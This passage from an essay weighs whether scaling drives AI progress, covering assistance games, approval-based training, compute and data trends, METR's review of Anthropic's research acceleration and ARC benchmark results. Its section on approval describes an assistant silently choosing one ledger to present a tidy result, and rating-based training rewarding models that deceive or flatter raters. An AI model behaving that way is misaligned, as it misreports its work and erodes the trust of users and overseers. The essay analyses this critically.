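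*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a setting in which a machine has a reason to find out what a person wants. The paper calls this a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, though later work usually calls it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot earns reward when she gets what she wants, such as her morning coffee, rather than when it gets coffee for itself, so information about θ is valuable to it.

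In their own example, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If it knows nothing else about θ, its best choice is 50 of each, which is always worth 50. If it could ask her and get an exact answer, it would make only paperclips or only staples whenever her preference was strong enough, and its average result would rise to about 67.8. The question is therefore worth asking if the burden on her is less than 17.8. This is the same rule as comparing *p* × *L* with *c* in the two-ledger case, but here the robot follows it because its reward depends on her getting what she wants.

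The game also gives the person a reason to teach. In the original example she can't answer questions, but she makes two items while the robot watches. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 4.1 more than the 90 staples. A learner that assumes she is doing what is best for her at each moment would misread a person who is trying to teach it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar case in a kitchen, where the cook waits because picking up any ingredient would probably suggest the wrong recipe.

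Assistance games stayed very small for years because the calculations grow quickly and someone has to supply a model of how people behave. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft. The assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network to predict the plan and the player's next action separately, and used search to choose the assistant's actions based on those predictions.

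In a test, human players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when they built alone. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would often remove others like them. This is good evidence that a machine can learn from corrections when its training gives it an incentive to. The improvement came from a different training method and a model of the player, and both can use more computing power.

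The players, however, had an easier job than the owner of the accounts folder because they could see a transparent blueprint of the finished house as they built. In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person likewise knows θ, and θ never changes. Neither setup covers an owner who hasn't decided what she wants.

Changing goals are easier to handle. One of Baker and colleagues' models gives the dot a fixed probability of switching goals after every step. If that probability is near zero, the whole path counts as evidence, and if it is one, only the latest step does. The version that best matched people's judgements used 0.25, which gives a goal less than a 6% chance of lasting ten steps. That suits a dot in a maze, but a partner would need a different rate for each kind of wish, because the owner's wish to keep seven years of records may last for decades while her plans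 for the afternoon change twice in a morning.

Wishes that a person hasn't formed yet are harder to learn, because a question can influence the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of survey questions changed the values people reported. If an assistant asks whether the invoices should go by date, the owner may agree and never consider sorting them by supplier. Showing her a small sample sorted each way would probably be better than asking, but the assistant would still be helping her form a preference as well as finding out what it is.

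### Approval as a substitute for intention

Developers usually ask people whether they like an answer, which is a simpler question than what they intend. Reinforcement learning on these ratings gives a model evidence about people that it couldn't get from text alone. But it rewards what raters approve of, which may not be what they want.

Raters can only judge what they notice. Suppose an assistant finds two versions of the March ledger. It can ask the owner which one is final, or it can pick one and hand over a tidy folder without mentioning the other. She might rate the tidy folder 9 out of 10 and the question 7. But if the assistant picks the wrong ledger half the time, and each mistake makes her lose ten hours, asking is by far the better response.

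More ratings wouldn't correct this. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of their average is 0.2 with 100 ratings and 0.02 with 10,000. The extra ratings only give the developer a more precise estimate of owners' two-point preference for the tidy folder.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can be fooled into rewarding unhelpful behaviour, so training can encourage a model to deceive them. They also argue that because developers usually train for a high rating on a single answer, training does little to reward hedging or asking a question that would help later. Tests can measure whether current models flatter people and avoid asking questions.

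Approval can also differ from behaviour when nobody is deceived. Maria might give top marks to a reply that recommends fruit, and then eat cake. Her rating and her choice of cake support different explanations in the table, and neither is automatically the better guide to what she wants. Treating approval as evidence of what people want is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is a crude assumption, but it lets people endorse something better than their habits.

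Developers can narrow the gap by changing what they reward. They could collect the rating after the audit, when the owner knows whether the folder was complete. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training a language model in an assistance game, where a second model plays the user and a third judges whether the conversation accomplished a task that only the user knew at the start. For programming, the goal could be to pass tests that the user can't see, so the assistant would be rewarded for finding bugs the user hadn't noticed. They haven't built this system, which would reduce the reward for fooling the user. But the tasks and tests would still have to represent what real users want, so developers would face part of the original problem again when writing them.

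### Which limits a human assistant would share

To see which of these are limits of scaling, suppose the owner hires a diligent person instead. He has handled paper and seen bears, so he doesn't have the octopus's problem. The octopus argument counts only against strict scaling, and only if the pretraining data is all text. Adding captioned pictures to the data is enough to make the argument no longer apply.

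The human assistant faces the same ambiguity about Maria as any machine would. He overcomes it because he shares most of the owner's assumptions about why people act as they do. A model can do the same to the extent that it has learned those assumptions, and scale may help it learn them.

Neither a person nor a language model can know about an unspoken plan to sell a firm, but both can ask. A model can learn to ask because its training text is full of questions. However, pretraining rewards it for predicting the questions people wrote, whether or not asking one would help its later users. This is a difficulty for strict scaling, because a developer has to add the incentive to ask helpful questions in a later stage of training.

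Being rewarded for approval is a problem for any learner, including an employee whose bonus depends on pleasing his boss. Strict scaling avoids this problem because pretraining involves no ratings, but broad scaling has it as long as its reinforcement learning relies on them. Supporters of broad scaling could accept all of these arguments and still expect scaling to be enough, if the "incremental improvements" they allow include changing what the model is rewarded for.

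## How much of recent progress came from scale

Supporters and critics of scaling disagree first about whether computing power has driven recent progress and whether developers can keep adding it. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much computing power has contributed because developers change many things at once and outsiders see only the combined result. Between one leading model and the next, a company may buy more chips, clean its data, extend its reinforcement learning, improve its training code and have its own agents run many of the experiments.

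### Bigger training runs

The computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024). Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, roughly 5 × 10²⁶. The largest training runs therefore grew about 1,600-fold in five years.

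But the best model hasn't always come from the largest training run. OpenAI released GPT-5, a better model than GPT-4.5, six months after it, in August 2025. Epoch concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train, even with reinforcement learning included. OpenAI could gain more by applying reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by paying for another huge pretraining run. This is strong evidence against strict scaling but weak evidence against broad scaling, because OpenAI had moved its spending to reinforcement learning, which also uses computing power.

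Physical limits on scaling are probably still some way off. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch examined electricity, chip production, data and delays inside the machines. They thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would be the tightest limit. Such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so developers would have to expect a very large return.

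### Running out of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Even 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. That would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-4's training took. In practice, developers train smaller models on many more tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the text sooner. They can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, but that further repetition eventually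 adds nothing.

Since then, synthetic data, which models generate, has eased the shortage. In its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared two ways of training a model on the same factual texts. A model trained ten times on the original texts answered 23.8% of short factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rephrased versions answered 28.9%. The rephrased versions contained no new facts, so they only helped the model learn more from the existing ones.

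Synthetic data can also do harm. Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer patterns in the original data and eventually produce nonsense. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that the damage stays limited if developers add synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. Synthetic data is most useful where a program can reject bad examples, as it can with mathematical proofs and code.

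### Reinforcement learning levels off

Amodei's claim that performance rises steadily with the logarithm of reinforcement learning lacks a published general law. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) came close to supplying one. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly on mathematics problems, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

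*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᵇ)

*R* is the success rate after training with computing power *C*, *R*₀ is the rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the computing power needed for half the possible gain, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, *C*ₘ is 1,000 processor hours and *b* is 1. The model reaches 40% after 1,000 hours, 56% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000. On a logarithmic chart, the middle of such a curve looks much like Amodei's straight line, so a developer who has seen only that part could easily expect the line to continue.

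However, the ceiling depends on the training method, and it was higher in runs that let the model reason for longer. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling than a small one, and it passed the small model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Pretraining scale therefore still matters after developers shift their spending to reinforcement learning, since it affects how much a model can gain from that training.

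The philosopher Toby Ord thinks reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, will soon become too expensive to scale. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used charts that OpenAI had published for o1. Raising o1's score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more inference compute, but by his reading would take about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. He estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

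Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total cost by only 9%. The next factor of ten raises the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about how quickly models are taking on longer tasks, uses similar reasoning to predict slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing costs.

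Ord's figure of a million depends heavily on one contest and one early model. Khatri and colleagues have since shown that better methods can raise the highest performance that reinforcement learning reaches, and Epoch noted that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible for the first time. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. None of this refutes Ord's point about the computing budget, because a developer can increase reinforcement learning from 1% to 100% of the computing power used for pretraining only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power, unless better methods use each operation more efficiently.

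### Better algorithms that need scale

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the amount of computing power it saves. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, they count it as a twofold gain. An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on this kind of accounting.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated the sources of the supposed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. The team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency each had added. Together, these innovations explained a factor of less than 10. Others described in the literature explained a further factor of less than 10, for a combined factor of less than 100, which left at least 99.5% of the supposed gain unexplained.

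Most of the efficiency gain appeared when the size of the models changed. Before 2017, leading language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer replaced it and compares all the words in a passage with one another. At small sizes the transformer saves little computing power, but its loss falls faster as computing power grows, so the saving increases with scale. Extrapolating this trend to the largest models of 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

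The 6,930 figure rests partly on extrapolation, but it seriously complicates any attempt to say what percentage of progress came from scale. If a transformer is five times as efficient as an LSTM in a small run and 500 times as efficient in a huge one, the extra factor of 100 required both the better design and the bigger computer. Supporters of scaling are right that computing power made the design valuable, and critics are right that much of that power would have been wasted without the design.

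### Why lower error doesn't reveal which abilities come next

More computing power lowers a model's loss, but people want to know what the model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored near zero, while the 13-billion-parameter model did much better.

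Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. That is 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 11% when *p* is 0.8, and 60% when *p* is 0.95. If researchers count correct digits instead, they see steady improvement. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

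They showed that much of the surprise is avoidable, but the jump is still real for the user. The owner of the accounts folder can't use a total with one wrong digit, so for her the model goes from useless to useful over a short range of *p*.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is harder to predict. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 will choose it if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5. A later paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), concluded that forecasters also have to predict how scale changes the probability of each wrong answer, which is very hard to infer from the average loss.

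Many of the forecasts made in 2026 avoid the problem by combining many tests into one score and extrapolating it over time. The best-known score is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, using the values that best fit the published results. A model's expected result on a benchmark depends on slope × (ability − difficulty), so Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150.

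A forecaster has to choose the shape of the trend. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration, it fitted seven curves, including a straight line, an exponential, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Curves that fit past data similarly well can give very different forecasts for next year. Separate lines would suggest that reasoning training brought a one-time change, while an exponential implies ever faster progress. None of the curves shows which abilities will come with a higher score.

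### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about these inputs comes from Anthropic, which let METR's researchers examine its internal records from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR published its conclusions on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power Anthropic used for different kinds of training, and measures of how efficient its pretraining and reinforcement learning had become. They also interviewed about 15 staff members. Mowshowitz notes in his commentary that Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

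The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the company's models improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. Allowing for weaknesses in the index, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

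Much of this depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic has used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. The technical document for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it included the newer models.

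METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that about 80% of today's speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae stresses that METR considers this share uncertain. If the 80% refers to the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these can't explain why it has lasted. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely makes important contributions alone.

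METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute was still growing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the project, treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The table applies this model to Aschenbrenner's estimate that the two contribute equally, and assumes that the index rises in step with the logarithm of that product.

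| Growth per year, in powers of ten | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Algorithms | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Share from training compute | 50% | 25% |

The rate of progress doubles even though training compute grows no faster than before, because algorithms improve three times as fast as they did. Growth in training compute provides a quarter of the new total. If Anthropic stopped adding training compute, the total would fall from 2 to at most 1.5, and probably lower, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. The table separates compute from algorithms more cleanly than the transformer results justify, since some algorithms would bring smaller gains if training runs stopped growing.

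Cotra then estimates how much work the AI would have to do to triple the rate at which algorithms improve. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in research, that rate grows with the square root of labour when the experiments stay the same, so tripling it would take nine times as much labour. After allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times as much, as if each researcher could do ten days of work in one.

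In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could do (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

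### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

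METR takes no payment from AI companies, and its researchers hadn't expected a large acceleration, so they had little reason to exaggerate. But they disagreed among themselves about the evidence, and readers have to trust their judgement about what caused the change, which is the most important question here.

Epoch's public index provides a partial check. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score from any company had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later update, with data to September 2026, put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index therefore shows progress accelerating around the time developers began training reasoning models and then staying fairly steady, with no second doubling in October 2025.

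Both results can be correct, because Epoch follows the best released model from any company, while METR followed one company and included unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that the released models alone would fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos, then a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling would be a return to a normal pace. Both indexes also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. If Anthropic releases the new models, outsiders can test whether they lie well above Epoch's trend.

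Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration. In August, Anthropic said that its rate of progress had not doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the risk report, but most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

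On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. The filing doesn't specify which models it means or how much acceleration Anthropic expects. The claim is therefore a company forecast and adds little to METR's evidence about what has already happened. McCandlish has promised a fuller analysis from Anthropic.

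### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI research will keep speeding itself up. In an essay written before METR's report, he says OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, that power is about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to better AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

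More agents may not help much either. About 10,000 of them worked on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow, but that number doesn't show how much each one added. In the experiments Naam reviews, more agents solved many problems faster, but on harder ones the gains from adding agents shrank quickly. Some forecasters assume the opposite. Naam cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

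His figure for experiments is less damaging than it looks. A shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments however good the agents are, and agents may help researchers choose better experiments. METR also measured how quickly the models improved, which is the result of the whole process. If the 1.9 is right, Anthropic got a large gain despite diminishing returns at individual steps.

But Naam's main claim is about the future, so METR's result doesn't refute it. A company could double its pace once and then get no faster, because each new improvement takes more work to find. In an analysis that Anthropic redacted, METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in that conclusion, and it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the project.

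### Experiments that would separate the inputs

A developer could test how much of its recent progress came from scale by training four models, using its 2024 methods and its current methods, each with the computing power of a large run from 2024 and of one today. Scale would be the main driver if the old methods produced most of the improvement when given today's computing power, and algorithms would be if the current methods produced most of it with the 2024 amount. If only the combination worked, nobody could divide the improvement between the two, as with the switch to transformers. Running outdated methods at today's scale would be expensive. Smaller runs would cost less, but Gundlach and colleagues showed that they can give badly wrong estimates of an algorithm's value.

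Some companies may publish part of what is needed. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has released figures for how the perplexity of its pretraining improved over time and asked others to do the same. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so Chinchilla's 14.4% in the earlier example corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9. A single curve over time combines the effects of computing power, data and algorithms. To separate them, OpenAI would also have to publish the computing power used for each point and use the same test text throughout.

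Another trial could measure the contribution of AI labour by giving some of a company's research teams its newest model and others a year-old one for six months. Each team would have the same number of chips for experiments, and the company would compare how much computing power their improvements save. It will take longer to find out whether the acceleration lasts. Naam's estimate of the feedback will look too low if Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate or rises through 2027 while its training compute grows no faster than before. If the pace falls back, he will probably have been right.

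Even a clear result would not settle whether progress made by AI researchers counts as scaling. AI systems that do research run on inference compute, so a company that buys chips to run more of them is scaling in the broad sense. If these systems discover a new way of learning like the one Sutskever is looking for, he will have been right that something was missing, even though scaled-up models found it.

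## Whether larger models handle new kinds of problem

A model can improve quickly on the tasks its developers train it for and still fail at unfamiliar ones, as Sutskever suspects today's models do. An autonomous partner would meet unfamiliar tasks constantly. The most closely watched evidence comes from ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test how efficiently a system learns a new skill.

### Three generations of ARC tasks

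In ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 benchmark, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is that every area enclosed by a green line turns yellow. Solvers need basic ideas such as objects, counting, and inside and outside, but no specialist knowledge.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced harder puzzles in the same format. Several rules may apply at once, or a rule may depend on context. For instance, shapes with a red outline might move left while shapes with a blue outline move right. ARC Prize (2025) said at the launch that each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts, while language models without reasoning training scored 0%. It said the puzzles exposed gaps that scaling alone would not close.

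ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize wanted to isolate four abilities: exploring, predicting what an action will do, working out the goal, and planning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that real-world tasks make the same demands on agents.

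### How quickly the scores rose

The best models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, reached 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its own model, GPT-6 Astra.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. The best score at its release was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's revised paper raised that figure to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto pointed out that models would reach the top of the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

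These percentages reflect both how many levels a model completes and how efficiently it plays them. For each completed level, a model earns (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1, where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the model used. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it earns 1%. A score of 62.7% could therefore mean that Astra finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on levels worth 63% of the marks and failed the rest. The second is probably closer, because ARC Prize observed that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

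People solved all the games, but not everyone would score 100%, because the March rules based *h* on the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses (the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves). The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

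| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from move to move, and the software summarises the history when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

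OpenAI had found in July that these settings mattered. Bigio and Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens.

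TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the many people, including TNW's own reporters, who compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. The criticism is fair, but the headline overstates the harness's effect. With settings similar to Astra's, Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the public games, where it did better than on the hidden ones. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model.

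The higher score also seems legitimate by Chollet's standard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The result weakens the case that AGI needs continual learning, because a model with fixed parameters learned new games once it could access its earlier reasoning, although a game is much shorter than six months of office work.

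ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone but doesn't call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and ARC Prize had said in March that a top score would not prove AGI. It had also expected models to keep needing more actions than people, but Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter. Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

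Developers have since released better models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points above the original on Artificial Analysis' general index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher still (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). ARC Prize doesn't appear to have published ARC-AGI-3 scores for either model. Scores with the Standard harness would be more informative, because those with the Provider Adapter are already close to the maximum.

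### Scale, search, tools or practice?

Outsiders don't know how much more computing power went into Astra than into its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. That is consistent with broad scaling, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Plain language models scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, which is evidence against strict scaling.

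Scale isn't always necessary for the grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining. These networks can only solve grid puzzles, so their results are weak evidence about general ability. The same report describes the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, tests it on the example pairs and revises it. One such system, built by the company Poetiq around Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 and cost $30 per task, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5.

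Tools can help even more. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could search its records and run its own programs. This is a vendor's claim, but ARC Prize saw something similar when it gave Astra a place to run code. In the maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then others to fight and to predict where the patrols would go.

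Tools that a model builds for itself are very different from a strategy that people build for it. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet argues that AGI shouldn't need this kind of help, since ordinary people don't.

Of the possible explanations for Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3, targeted training is the hardest to rule out. ARC Prize credits the score to better logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making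 a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

This is what we would expect if Sutskever's suspicion about training tasks is right. But Witness is only one test, and we can't tell from it what data Anthropic used. Even if Anthropic trained on similar games, Opus 5 still had to generalise to the hidden ones. Amodei could describe such training as the varied practice he thinks will eventually produce general skill. The Witness result suggests that some of Opus 5's skill was still narrow.

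### Research mathematics

Mathematics is another check, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved or published. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that by September 2026 Astra had solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

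In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, so scores from before and after the corrections aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI funded much of the benchmark and has access to many of the problems, although Epoch withholds some.

The questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind are closer to real research, because nobody knows in advance whether a solution is within reach. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and colleagues used Gemini to examine 700 that a public database listed as open. They resolved 13, but for eight of these Gemini had found an already published solution. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

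Models have advanced considerably since then. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentioned a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude for the proof checker Lean, but he had not yet covered the claim. If it is true, the proof would be far more impressive than any benchmark score.

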